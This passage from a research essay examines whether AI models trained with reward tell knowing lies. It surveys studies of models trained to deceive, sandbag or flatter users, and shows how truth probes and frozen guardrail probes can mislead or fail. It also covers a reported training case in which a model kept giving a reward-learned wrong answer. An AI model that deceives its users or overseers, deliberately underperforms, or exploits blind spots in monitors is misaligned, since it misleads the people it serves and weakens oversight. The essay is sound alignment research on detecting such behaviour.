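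Wang and colleagues found signs of a similar lean in a model trained to do mathematics badly unless the prompt contained a password. They had the model write the user's next message after its own solution, and counted how often that imagined user said the solution was wrong. This happened for 77% of the wrong solutions and 40% of the correct ones. The gap suggests that the model can partly tell them apart, but an admission of error is weak evidence on its own because it also follows so many correct solutions.

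They also considered whether extra training makes a model forget its training to lie, but fine-tuning the models on unrelated material, such as code and web text, had a clearly smaller effect than honesty fine-tuning. Forgetting is a bigger problem for the claim about 5G. If reward had changed what the assistant believes, further training might change the belief back, and the true answer would return even though the model had hidden nothing. Cooney and colleagues similarly warn that the data used to reverse a model's training in secrecy may restore the earlier belief. They are also wary of starting a model's answer with words that contain part of the solution.

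The data sheet adds another difficulty. Wang and colleagues can rule out that honesty training supplied new facts, but in the shop example the fact is in the prompt. Honesty training might teach an assistant that answers out of habit to read the sheet first. Its correct answer would then show only that it could find out the truth, not that it knew the truth when it made the false claim. Recovery of the correct answer is therefore evidence against a distorted belief, provided that the intervention hasn't changed the belief back, but it can't distinguish a lie from a habit.

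Cooney and colleagues suggest going further and using reinforcement learning to train a model to confess when asked whether it lied. That would reward the confession itself. If the grader could not check whether each confession was true, the model might learn to confess to everything, for the same reason that the shop's assistant learned to say "yes". If the grader rewarded only accurate confessions on known cases, the model would still have to extend that honesty to cases nobody can check.

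### Why proving a lie takes a lie detector

To measure how well a lie detector works, researchers need examples they know are lies. Under the definition most of them use, they must show that the model believes the opposite of what it says. Cooney and colleagues point out that showing this is itself a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that some existing method can expose, at least in some setting, and the detector's score doesn't measure how well it catches any others.

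A survey of seven families of openly available models trained to deceive found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Some studies had checked only that the behaviour appeared when it should. One set of models was trained to underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging, and its developers wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". If so, a lie detector that misses these models may not have failed, because they may not have been lying.

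Cooney and colleagues tried to manage the circularity by checking belief in one place and testing detectors in another. They fine-tuned models with 27 billion parameters to reveal a hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. One model believed that its user was a woman. The researchers kept only responses whose reasoning showed the belief clearly. But the training examples had included reasoning, so the model might have learned to write about a belief it did not otherwise have. They therefore tested it on new tasks that required the belief but did not ask about it. French, for example, marks a speaker's gender in some verb forms, so a model that thinks its user is a woman should translate "I went" as "je suis allée".

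The two versions of these models, one assuming a woman and the other a man, used the trained gender in an average of 60% of such cases when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. In the same tests, an earlier model that other researchers had trained to treat the user as a woman assumed a man 23% of the time. A model trained to hide its ability in mathematics reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems, including one type that disguised the mathematics as an interview puzzle. No model should be expected to reach 100%, because many of these tasks can be answered acceptably without using the belief.

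The method still favours some detectors. A judge that reads the model's reasoning did best in the comparison, which Cooney and colleagues attribute partly to having selected cases where the reasoning revealed the belief. They also suggest that making a belief visible to several methods may make it easier for other methods to detect. The test cases would then be easier to detect than lies that had not been made visible in this way.

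The same selection would remove many of the disputed cases among reward-shaped claims. Suppose the shop's assistant reasons only that "the customer wants 5G, so confirm it". That reasoning would fit a habit, a changed belief, or a lie whose reasons the assistant did not write down. The filter would discard the response because the reasoning contains no sign that the assistant believed "4G". Keeping only clear cases is right for testing a lie detector, but the share of knowing lies among those cases does not measure how often reward produces them.

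Cooney and colleagues group the available evidence into behaviour, internal readings and how the model acquired the belief, and they do not claim that any one kind is enough. The last kind often rests on the assumption that a model keeps the widely known facts it learned before fine-tuning. That assumption is reasonable for most uses, but it is circular when the question is whether reward changed a belief. A tester then has to show that the belief survived, using behaviour that the reward did not shape or a reading of the model's activations.

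## Whether truth readable in the activations is truth the model holds

A truth probe learns from labelled examples, so it can pick up anything that correlates with truth in those examples. Before reward training, the answer a model is about to give usually does. Rewarding false claims breaks that correlation, so a probe that had learned to read the answer will seem to show that the truth has vanished from the activations. Jayabahu (2026) studied this problem in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, using a game simple enough to distinguish the possible readings.

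### A bit told to an ally and its opposite to a rival

Each round starts with a system prompt that states a secret bit, such as "The access flag is currently set to 1." The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a single letter in a code the user supplies, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The code changes between rounds so that no letter always stands for the same value.

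Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, by rewarding it for lying to rivals. A truthful answer scored +1 with an ally and −2 with a rival, while a false answer scored −1 with an ally and +1.5 with a rival. After training, three copies with different random seeds gave rivals a false answer in every test round and allies a truthful one in at least 99.8% of rounds.

Jayabahu then trained a linear probe to predict the secret bit from the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model writes its letter. The probe was trained only on ally rounds, where the model is honest. On new rival rounds, its AUROC at the last layer averaged 0.006, so rounds with a bit of 1 almost always scored below rounds with a bit of 0. Other researchers have also reported truth probes that fall below chance after reward training. A below-chance score does not by itself show that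 a model has stopped representing the truth or has learned to hide it.

The labels allow another explanation. The table compares the secret bit with the *prescribed answer*, the one the game calls for and rewards.

| Round | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally rounds the two columns are identical, so labeling each round with its secret bit gives the probe the same training data as labeling it with the prescribed answer, and the resulting probes are the same. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. The shop's assistant would present the same problem if it told engineers the truth about 5G and told customers whatever sold the phone. A probe trained on its conversations with engineers could be reading either the phone's network or the answer the assistant was about to give.

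### Why the two scores add up to one

On rival rounds, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the bit. Let s₁ be the probe's score on a random rival round with a bit of 1, and s₀ its score on one with a bit of 0. If ties count as half,

AUROC for the bit = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ · P(s₁ = s₀).

For the prescribed answer the two kinds of round swap roles, because a bit of 0 calls for the answer 1:

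AUROC for the prescribed answer = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ · P(s₁ = s₀).

Either s₁ is higher, s₀ is higher, or they are equal, so the two AUROCs always sum to 1. Four invented rounds show how this works.

| Rival round | Secret bit | Prescribed answer | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Pairing each round whose bit is 1 with each round whose bit is 0 gives A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D. The round whose bit is 1 scores higher only in B–D, so the AUROC for the bit is 0.25. In the other three pairs, the round whose prescribed answer is 1 scores higher, so the AUROC for the prescribed answer is 0.75.

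By the same rule, an AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit is an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe that read the prescribed answer would produce this result even if the model still represented the bit perfectly. But the probe could instead be reading the model's own answer, which is the same whenever the model plays without errors. The activations clearly contain information about the bit, because reversing the probe's scores would raise its AUROC on rival rounds to 0.994. The model's behaviour also supports this, since the model needs some information about the bit to give every rival the opposite.

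Probes fitted on ally rounds also worked well in earlier layers. In one of the three copies, the AUROC on rival rounds reached 1.000 before it dropped to 0.354 at layer 26 of 42 and 0.008 at layer 27. A researcher who looked only at the last layer would have missed this.

The drop can also be sudden during training. In one run with Llama-3.1-8B, the last-layer AUROC stayed at 1.000 until the model was lying to rivals in about 94% of rounds. It was 0.828 when the model lied in 95.9% of rounds and 0.372 at 96.4%, and then fell to 0. Another measure, of how well the middle layers separated the two values of the bit, stayed at 1.000 at all 41 checkpoints, so the model still encoded the true value after the last-layer AUROC collapsed.

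### Fitting the probe where truth and answer differ

The remedy is to include rounds where the two labels disagree. Jayabahu fitted a second probe on ally and rival rounds together, again labelling each round with its bit. The table shows the last-layer AUROC on rival rounds for both probes. The Llama and Mistral models in the last two rows learned to give every rival the same answer.

| Model and training | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted on allies only | Probe fitted on both |
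|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward (three copies) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward, larger steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward with equal pay for both roles | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, told to lie in the prompt | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward, one constant answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, reward, one constant answer | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

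The second probe's results mean the activations must contain something closer to the bit itself than the prescribed answer and the user's role. The bit equals the prescribed answer for an ally and its opposite for a rival, and no weighted sum of answer and role gives that result. The second probe also can't be the first one reversed, because that would rank rival rounds correctly but ally rounds in reverse. Jayabahu notes as a weakness that the mixed probe had about 700 examples and the ally-only probe about 350, and no test gave them equal numbers. The bit is clearly recoverable, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

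The two constant-answer models are the closest match in the game to a habitual misreport. The Llama model told every rival that the bit was 1, and the Mistral model told every rival that it was 0. Because the bits were random, each was wrong about half the time, and its overall lying rate looked like that of a model that lies only sometimes. Only splitting the rate by the true bit revealed the constant answer. A probe that read the model's actual answer should have given all these rival rounds similar scores and an AUROC near 0.5. The ally-only probes reached 0.815 and 0.969, so they seem to read something closer to the truth in these two models, although the same fitting method had read something closer to the prescribed answer in other models.

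Jayabahu found no rule by which a probe score below chance marks a lie and a score above chance marks a habit. Across models, neither the rate of lying nor the model's confidence in its answers to rivals predicted which probes would fall below chance.

A fall below chance also doesn't seem to be specific to reward training. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ally-only probe scored 0.000 after reward training and 0.985 to 0.998 when a prompt told the model to lie, but the prompted model played imperfectly, lying to rivals in only 73.5% of rounds and answering allies correctly in 90.2%. Jayabahu then compared eight pairs of Gemma and Qwen models in which both the reward-trained and the prompted version played perfectly, and the probe scored 0.000 on all of them.

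### What a perfect score leaves open

A fact is *decodable* if a classifier can recover it from the activations, whether or not the model uses it. The 1.000 scores show that the bit is decodable, which meets the accuracy standard for belief but none of the others. The system prompt states the bit, and in the reward-trained Gemma model the mixed probe read it perfectly as early as layer 4. The probe may be reading a copy of the prompt that the model carries without treating it as true or false.

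The shop's data sheet creates the same problem. Suppose a probe learns to separate 4G phones from 5G phones while the assistant reads their sheets, and still gives the right answer for the phone that the assistant misdescribes. If every sheet in its training examples was accurate, the probe may have learned what the sheet lists rather than what the assistant believes the phone supports. It would then give the right answer even if the assistant had come to believe, wrongly, that sheets often leave out faster networks. To tell whether the probe tracks the sheet or the assistant's belief, a researcher would need examples where the assistant should distrust the sheet, such as an obvious misprint for a famous phone.

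Jayabahu tested a version of the game in which the model has to work out the bit. The prompt might give queue P 74 items and queue Q 21, and set the bit to 1 if P holds fewer than Q. The bit depends on both which queue is longer and which way the rule runs, and a linear probe can't combine those two facts by itself. For a prompted Gemma model, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16, then rose to 1.000 in later layers. This delay suggests the model computed the bit, since a copied bit would have been readable much earlier.

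No model deceived reliably in this version. In two of the tests, models prompted to lie gave rivals false answers in 54.5% and 63.9% of rounds, and gave even allies the right answer only 73.3% and 86.3% of the time. Three attempts at reward training also failed to teach a model to treat allies and rivals differently. The game therefore never produced a model that had to work out the truth and had learned from reward to reliably state the opposite.

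In one test of the harder version with Llama-3.1-8B, a probe recovered the computed bit with an AUROC of 0.96 at the last layer, but the model gave allies the right answer in only 49% of rounds, even though it had no reason to mislead them. If we judge belief by answers to a neutral question, this model does not believe the true answer, although a classifier can read it from the activations.

Even if a probe is right whenever the model is wrong, the model may not be suppressing the truth on the way to its answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* gives a counterexample that can be adapted to the shop. Suppose the assistant always gives "yes" a score of 0, and gives "no" a score of −2 for 5G phones and −1 for 4G phones. It always says "yes" because 0 is higher. A probe can identify every 4G phone from the activations, but so can anyone who sees the score for "no".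 The information that a phone is 4G reaches the output, but its effect on the scores is too small to change the answer.

In this example, the model's wrong answers are all about 4G phones. A useless probe that always output "4G" would therefore also be correct in all of these cases, so a fair test has to include the phones the model gets right.

### Frozen and refitted probes

A researcher can track truth in a model's activations through reward training by keeping the old probe or fitting a new one. The table shows what each result from applying both probes to the trained model supports.

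| Result after training | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The frozen probe still ranks true above false | The old direction still carries the distinction | Whether that direction stood for truth or for something that went with it |
| The frozen probe fails, but a refitted one works | The distinction is still decodable in another direction | Whether the model uses it as it did before |
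| Both fail | A linear probe cannot find the distinction at that layer and token | Whether it exists elsewhere or in a form that the probe cannot read |

Refitting a probe for each condition can suggest a difference in the activations that isn't there. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 system prompts that varied in how strongly they asked for lies to rivals, and left the model's weights unchanged. Probes trained only on ally rounds, one for each prompt, had AUROCs on rival rounds between 0.080 and 1.000. A single probe trained on one prompt and applied unchanged to the other 14 stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. The gap was widest on a prompt where the refitted probe scored 0.080 on rival rounds and the frozen one scored 0.986. Both probes classified every held-out ally round for that prompt correctly, so testing on ally rounds couldn't reveal that they had learned different things.

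A frozen probe can fail because the information is now encoded in a different direction. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, with a public version trained with GRPO on grade-school mathematics. The probes distinguished reasoning problems from factual-recall questions, so they were not truth probes. Probes fitted separately to each model reached an AUROC of 1.00, but the cosine similarity between their directions averaged about 0.45 across layers, with a minimum of about 0.17. Bottman and Oblomkov cite this result as a reason that a frozen probe gives separate evidence.

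The low similarity doesn't prove that the old direction would have failed. Nabi also found that two methods of fitting a direction to the same model could both reach an AUROC near 1 yet produce directions with a similarity as low as 0.73. When two groups are easy to separate, many directions will separate them.

Probes for other properties show the same pattern after fine-tuning on examples. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that retrained probes recovered most of the performance that frozen ones had lost. The information was usually still present, but in a direction the old probe did not read.

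A frozen probe can also survive because the model has barely changed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports an early run that included models trained by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations were almost identical to those of the starting models, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998. The old probe's AUROC hardly changed, but the paper excludes these models from its main analysis because they changed too little to test whether a probe survives change.

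A frozen probe's cutoff can also become unreliable while the probe still ranks prompts about as well as before. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes for harmful prompts to flag about 1% of harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to updated versions of the same models. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although no AUROC in the main comparisons moved by more than 0.0058. That rise is not a good reason to think the updated model had come to believe that more of its prompts were harmful.

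### The aliasing question for the Datalog probe

Bottman and Oblomkov fitted their frozen probe on a model that almost always gave the true verdict. The probe could therefore have learned to detect either the truth or the verdict the model was about to give, as could a probe fitted only on ally rounds.

The sum-to-one rule doesn't apply to the collapsed models, because they answered DERIVABLE for nearly every goal instead of giving the opposite of the truth. They resemble the two models that gave every rival a constant answer. If the probe read only the model's verdict, it couldn't distinguish between most goals, and its AUROC would be close to 0.5. The measured values were all above 0.9, so the probe wasn't reading only the verdict.

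They don't rule out a probe that measures how strongly the model leans toward DERIVABLE. In the toy assistant, the general push toward "yes" raised the log-odds of that answer from −2 to +1 for 4G phones and from +2 to +5 for 5G phones. A probe that measured these log-odds would still rank every 5G phone above every 4G phone, but at its old cutoff of 0 it would call both kinds 5G. The Datalog scores followed this pattern.

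The claim that the collapsed models still represent the difference survives this objection. Even if the probe detects only the model's lean toward DERIVABLE, that lean still varies with the truth, so the model must have had information about which goals were derivable. The accuracy of the refitted probes supports the same conclusion, because they could not have used a constant verdict as a shortcut.

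The objection that the probe reads a copy of the prompt also applies less to the Datalog result, because no prompt states whether the goal is derivable and the paired problems offer no superficial clue. The Datalog models come closer than any in the ally and rival game to a reward-trained model that makes false claims about something it had to work out, although they do so by always giving the same answer.

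The position of the scores was the main sign in this experiment that reward might have changed a belief, but it is harder to interpret. Shire and Kim show that an ordinary update can move scores across a cutoff, so the crossing alone is weak evidence. In the Datalog runs that ended honest, though, the frozen probe stayed accurate at its original cutoff, so the large shift accompanied the collapse, not GRPO in general. The shift could reflect a changed belief or a change in the answer the model was preparing to give.

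In partly honest models, the probe doesn't simply reproduce the model's verdict. At the end of one run with p·r/b at 0.93, the model answered UNDERIVABLE on only 35% of underivable goals. The frozen probe was still 87.1% accurate over both kinds of goal, so if it classified all the derivable ones correctly, it was right on roughly three quarters of the underivable ones. The model might be withholding a truth that the probe detects, or the probe might be detecting how strongly the model leans toward an answer and applying a different cutoff from the model's own.

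In the collapsed models, the frozen probe's ranking was also more accurate slightly earlier in the network. Bottman and Oblomkov report AUROCs of at least 0.99 at layer 25 in all ten, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 at layer 27. This resembles the ally and rival game, where probes fitted on honest rounds recovered the bit from the middle layers and failed only near the output. The pattern suggests that later layers mix the truth with the answer the model is about to give, but a gap of two layers in one small model is weak evidence.

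A researcher could apply the remedy from the game to the Datalog model. Before reward training, the model would answer some problems honestly and others with a prompt that asks for the wrong verdict. A probe trained on both sets would have to detect derivability regardless of the verdict the model was about to give. The researcher would then freeze the probe and test it on the collapsed models. If it still placed underivable goals on the correct side of the cutoff, the original shift would look like a change in the answer. If their scores crossed the cutoff again, a changed belief would become more plausible, provided that the same cutoff still worked in the runs that stayed honest.

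## Whether the true answer plays a part when the false one is given

Even if a probe can read the true answer from a model's activations, that information may not affect what the model says, and then there is no conflict to detect. If the shop's assistant were in conflict when it told a customer that the 4G phone supports 5G, the activations that encode "4G" would make "no" more likely, but something else would have a stronger effect in favor of "yes".

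The toy assistant shows how a researcher could tell the difference. Its truth signal t is −1 for a 4G phone. The table gives the chance that each of three versions of the assistant says "yes" about such a phone, before and after a researcher deletes the signal (sets t to 0) or reverses it (sets t to +1).

| Role of the truth signal | Log-odds of "yes" | Unedited | Signal deleted | Signal reversed |
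|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes "yes" and loses | 2t + 3 | 73% | 95% | 99% |
| Gives the model an answer to invert | −2t | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| None | 3 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

All three versions usually mislead the customer, and a probe could read t perfectly in each, so only the edits distinguish them. The inverting version resembles the models that learned to tell rivals the opposite of a secret bit. Its answer depends completely on the truth, but nothing inside it pushes toward the honest answer.

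### Watching an answer form

One way to look for a contest between the true and false answers is the *logit lens*, which applies the model's last step to the activations h at an earlier layer l. It computes softmax(W · Norm(h)), where W is the classifier and Norm is the model's final rescaling. The result is the answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer. Another way is *activation patching*, which copies activations between runs. Du and colleagues used it to find where models store facts.

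In an example from *Not Just RLHF* (2026), a model is pressured to answer A to a multiple-choice question whose right answer is D. Through the lens, A first overtakes D at layer 17. But copying in the layer-16 activations from a run without pressure brings the probability of D back up, so the pressure had already had an effect by layer 16. The lens shows when a preference becomes readable as an answer, which can be later than when it forms.

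*When Truth Is Overridden* used both methods on sycophancy. Its prompts put a wrong opinion ("I believe the right answer is B") before a multiple-choice question, and seven models agreed with that opinion 63.7% of the time on average. At each layer, a score places an option x between the least and most favoured of the four:

(l_x − min)/(max − min + ε),

where l_x is the lens's raw score for x, min and max are the lowest and highest of the four raw scores, and ε prevents division by zero. With raw scores of 3, 5, 1 and 2 for A to D, B gets 1 and A gets 0.5. By this score, Llama-3.1-8B never strongly preferred the correct answer once the user had given an opinion. Without the opinion, the correct answer gained ground in the same layers where the user's answer otherwise took over.

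The paper describes this as an override of learned knowledge, but its scores fit a weaker description, in which the opinion stops the correct preference from forming. The patching results don't settle which description is right. Copying activations from the run without the opinion reduced agreement with it, and copying in the other direction induced agreement, but both copies were made at layer 32, that model's last. The answer is almost fixed by then, so the experiment came close to copying the answer.

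A model can also represent the true answer and not use it, even when it hasn't been rewarded for lying or asked to lie. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tested models on questions about cause and effect where the right answer goes against common sense. Probes recovered the right answer with an accuracy of at least 0.94. The models were almost always right when they had to choose between options A and B, but confidently wrong when asked for a yes or no. The information affected the output in one format and not the other, much as an assistant could be right with engineers and wrong with customers.

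### Lies on instruction

The clearest evidence that a model can use the truth to produce a falsehood comes from models prompted to lie. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023) studied Llama-2-70b-chat on easy true-or-false statements. With the most effective lying prompts, the model was right less than 5% of the time. A model that guessed or always said "true" would be right about half the time, so a score near zero means that the model worked out the truth and inverted it.

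Campbell and colleagues fitted probes under an honest prompt and tested them under a lying one. Many of these probes worked well in the early and middle layers. After about layer 23, some were right only about 10% of the time, because the directions separating true from false statements had reversed. They then patched individual attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Copying the outputs of 46 heads, 0.9% of the total, from the honest run raised the model's accuracy on scientific facts under the lying prompt from 4.4% to 83%. Patching the same heads brought accuracy on five other topics to between 40% and 72%.

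This shows where lying and honesty differ inside the model, but it doesn't show that the true answer is present and suppressed when the model lies. The copied outputs came from a run that was about to answer honestly, so they may have brought the true answer with them.

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, followed the same reversal through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and two other models. They measured the direction from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones, once under an honest prompt and once under a lying prompt. The two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers, then perpendicular, then almost opposite. Prompts that told the model to agree with a wrong user produced the same rotation, and so did having the model play a salesman with a reason to overstate a product's quality. The rotation did not appear for questions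 that the model reliably got wrong for lack of knowledge.

The rotation also appeared when the model had to describe where an object was from another person's viewpoint, so it is not specific to deception. It may only reflect the change from representing the fact to representing the answer. Yang and colleagues kept only the trials in which the model did lie, so every answer in the lying condition was the opposite of the truth. The same aliasing misled the probes in the ally and rival game. Patching a few heads changed both the answers and the rotation, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the two probably share a cause, not that one produces the other.

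The frozen probe showed no such reversal in the collapsed Datalog models, which is consistent with both a habit and lying with the same answer every time.

An instruction to lie changes the input but not the weights, so the same network can still answer honestly and the researcher always has an honest run to compare. Training with reward does change the weights, and it can weaken or remove the link these studies find from the true answer to the one given.

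### A signal that holds agreement back

Deleting a signal avoids the problem of copied answers because it adds nothing from another run. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked the attention heads of twelve open models by how strongly their output differed between true and false statements, and again by how strongly it differed between users with right and wrong opinions. The median overlap between the top heads in the two rankings was 67%. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model, silencing the shared heads raised agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 81% but barely changed accuracy at judging facts, which went from 69% to 70%.

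This matches the first row of the toy table, where deleting the truth signal makes the false answer more common. Pandey concludes that when these models give in, "they register the error and agree anyway". The experiment does not quite show this. Gemma resisted the wrong opinion 72% of the time, so silencing the heads mostly made it agree where it had resisted. This shows that the heads hold agreement back, but not what they were doing in the 28% of cases where the model agreed. They may have been active but outweighed, or failed to detect the error. Comparing their activity on those prompts with their activity on the resisted ones would help to tell which.

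If these heads were the model's only way of detecting false statements, silencing them should have reduced its factual accuracy, but accuracy did not change. Either other parts of the network carry the same information, or the heads contribute more to the model's disagreeing with a false statement than to its detecting one. In the 70-billion-parameter models, silencing the heads had no reliable effect, which Pandey attributes to redundancy, although removing the corresponding direction from the activations still raised agreement in Llama-3.3-70B by 27 percentage points.

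Pandey also compared models before and after further training. From Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B, agreement with wrong opinions fell from 39% to 3.5%, while the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. This shows that the signal can survive training that makes a model more honest. The study's closest case to a reward-shaped false claim is the change from Mistral-7B to Zephyr-7B, where DPO on preference data came with a 3.6-fold rise in sycophancy. The two head rankings correlated about as well afterwards (0.848) as before (0.846). But a stable ranking shows only that the same heads still respond to errors, not that their response still affects the answer.

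### Before and after the written reasoning

A model that reasons in writing before it answers has more time to commit to a false answer and more chances to correct it. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for when the model's answer is settled. They gave multiple-choice questions to Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B, with and without a hint toward one option. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer attributed to the model itself, or a tag in the question's markup. They called a response *motivated* if the model chose the hinted option but had chosen a different one without the hint. For the expert and markup hints, they excluded responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint.

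Probes on the activations before the first word of reasoning predicted which responses would be motivated, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.82 across models, question sets and kinds of hint. On the narrower task of telling motivated responses from those where the model would have picked the hinted option anyway, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model that read the entire reasoning. Probes at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and by less for Llama.

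Much of the outcome is therefore predictable before the model writes an argument for it, but that doesn't mean the model has already rejected a better answer. A probe could do well by detecting that the model is unsure about the question, since uncertainty would make any hint more persuasive. Results on the four question sets partly fit this explanation, as the models followed hints more often on commonsense questions than on algebra.

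Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to recover which option the hint had named. In one setting with Qwen, probe accuracy at layer 20 was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, fell toward chance (0.25) in the middle, and rose to 0.95 at the end. They interpret this as the model returning to the hint when it is about to answer, but leave open whether the hint drives the answer. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) approached this question by patching activations between prompts with and without a suggestion. In its examples, the output moves toward the other prompt's version, though these are individual cases.

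All of this tracks the false answer. To track the true one, a researcher could train a probe to recover the option the model chose without the hint, and apply it throughout the same reasoning. If the probe could still recover that option at the end, and deleting the option's representation made the hinted answer more likely, the model would be arguing against an answer it still represented. If the representation faded partway through and never returned, the reasoning would look more like a change of mind. This study also applied pressure through a hint in the prompt, whereas Howe and Carroll's copies of Llama learned their motivated arguments from reward.

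### An answer that kept coming out wrong

In one documented case, a model worked out the true answer but gave a false one learned from reward. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 calls this *answer thrashing*. During training, the model worked on a geometry problem whose correct answer was 24, but an incorrect grading label gave higher reward for 48. In the transcript, the model works out 24 and sometimes states it, but keeps writing 48 when it tries to give the final answer. The transcript includes the line "I keep writing 48 by accident." At the end, the model multiplies out the equation correctly, gets 24, and then gives 48 as the final answer.

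Anthropic used an attribution graph, a map of which internal features contributed to an output, to trace the 48 back to a feature for saying "48". That feature was already active while the model was processing the problem statement, before it had done any calculation. This is the closest the evidence comes to showing a plain reflex, in which the model recognises the problem and gives an answer whatever the algebra yields.

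The episode is also a conflict, in a more literal sense than any found by probes. The model writes out the correct result, 24, then switches between 24 and 48 over many attempts before finally answering 48. By the definitions used for the shop, that answer is a knowing lie, because the model represents the truth, treats it as true and asserts something else. It is also a habitual misreport, because it comes from a learned pattern that operates regardless of the truth, so the two explanations are not exclusive. The model conceals nothing, since it states in its reasoning that it is about to give the wrong number.

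There is also slight evidence for the third explanation, mistaken belief. An activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's activations in words, returned "the standard answer is 48" when applied to part of the problem statement. If that description is accurate, the model may have stored 48 as a fact about this problem, so that a remembered answer competed with a calculated one.

In April 2026 Anthropic estimated that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of training transcripts for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6's training. It also withdrew part of the original explanation after finding the same behaviour on things like variable names in code, where no faulty label was involved. Memorised sequences of many kinds can apparently cause it. These rates don't measure how often reward teaches a false answer, because a model whose habit met no resistance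 would answer 48 at once, without thrashing.

### The edits that reward-trained models still need

The editing experiments are evidence against pure indifference in models that lie on instruction or resist a user's wrong opinion, because changing the relevant activations changes the answer. None of them edited a model that reward had taught to give the false answer as its normal reply, so they don't show the same for claims learned from reward. Anthropic does not report deleting the "say 48" feature to see whether the model would then answer 24.

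Patching such a model is harder because it may have no honest run to copy from. A researcher could copy activations from the version before reward training. Du and colleagues found that this kind of copying usually worked between an original model and its assistant version, but here the copied activations might carry the honest answer along with the truth. A cleaner test is to delete the information about the truth. In the collapsed Datalog models, the researcher would remove the direction that separates derivable from underivable goals, then compare the effect on the verdict for an underivable goal with the effect of removing a random direction of the same size.

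The effect would have to be measured in log-odds, because these models almost never give the honest verdict. Suppose the toy assistant's push toward "yes" has grown to 8 while the truth still has a weight of 2. It says "yes" about a 4G phone 99.8% of the time, and deleting the truth signal raises that to 99.97%. Counting answers would show almost no effect, and the assistant would seem indifferent to the truth. But the log-odds would rise from 6 to 8, which shows that the truth signal was still making the false answer less likely.

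If the log-odds didn't move either, the truth would play no part in the "yes". That would fit a habit, but it would also fit a seller who knows the phone is 4G and has decided to say "yes" to every customer. The rest of the reply might show which it is. A seller who knows the truth has a reason to keep the customer away from the data sheet, or to talk about the camera instead of the network. If deleting the truth signal made the assistant stop doing this for 4G phones while the "yes" stayed the same, the truth would have been shaping the deception through the rest of the reply.

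## What each explanation means for lie detectors

A conflict detector can only find a conflict that exists. Suppose the shop collects 100 false claims its assistant made to customers, of which 40 were knowing lies, 35 were habitual misreports and 25 came from distorted beliefs. These shares are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. If the shop's detector flags 90% of knowing lies and 5% of all other statements, it flags 36 of the lies and 3 of the other 60 claims, or 39 in total.

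### One detector, two scores

A tester who knows how the assistant came to make each false claim will count 40 lies, of which the detector flagged 36 and missed 4. The other 57 unflagged claims involved no conflict for the detector to find. If the tester instead labels every false claim a lie, they will conclude that the detector caught 39 lies and missed 61.

The choice of labels changes balanced accuracy too. The table adds 100 honest statements, of which the detector flags 5.

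| What the tester counts as a lie | Lies flagged | Other statements cleared | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every false claim | 39 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Knowing lies only | 36 of 40 | 152 of 160 | 0.925 |

AUROC falls in the same way. If the detector scores habits and distorted beliefs no differently from honest statements, its measured AUROC is

f · A + (1 − f) · 0.5,

where f is the share of knowing lies among the false claims and A is the detector's AUROC on those lies. With f at 0.4, even a detector with an A of 0.98 would appear to have an AUROC of about 0.69.

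The tester can't work out how good the detector is from the 39 flags alone. The same count would also fit 60 lies and a detector that catches 62% of them, or 100 lies and a detector that catches 39%. If the false-alarm rate really is 5%, the tester can conclude only that there were at least 36 lies, since with fewer, even a detector that caught every lie would have flagged fewer than 39 claims.

An unflagged false claim is a miss for a lie detector only if the claim was a lie. But 61 of the shop's customers received false information without a warning, so a detector can be good at finding lies and still protect customers badly.

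### Models that researchers trained to lie

Published tests often lack the labels this calculation needs. Cooney and colleagues checked seven families of open models trained to deceive for evidence that each model believed the opposite of what it said.

| Family | What the models learned to do | Evidence of a contrary belief |
|---|---|---|
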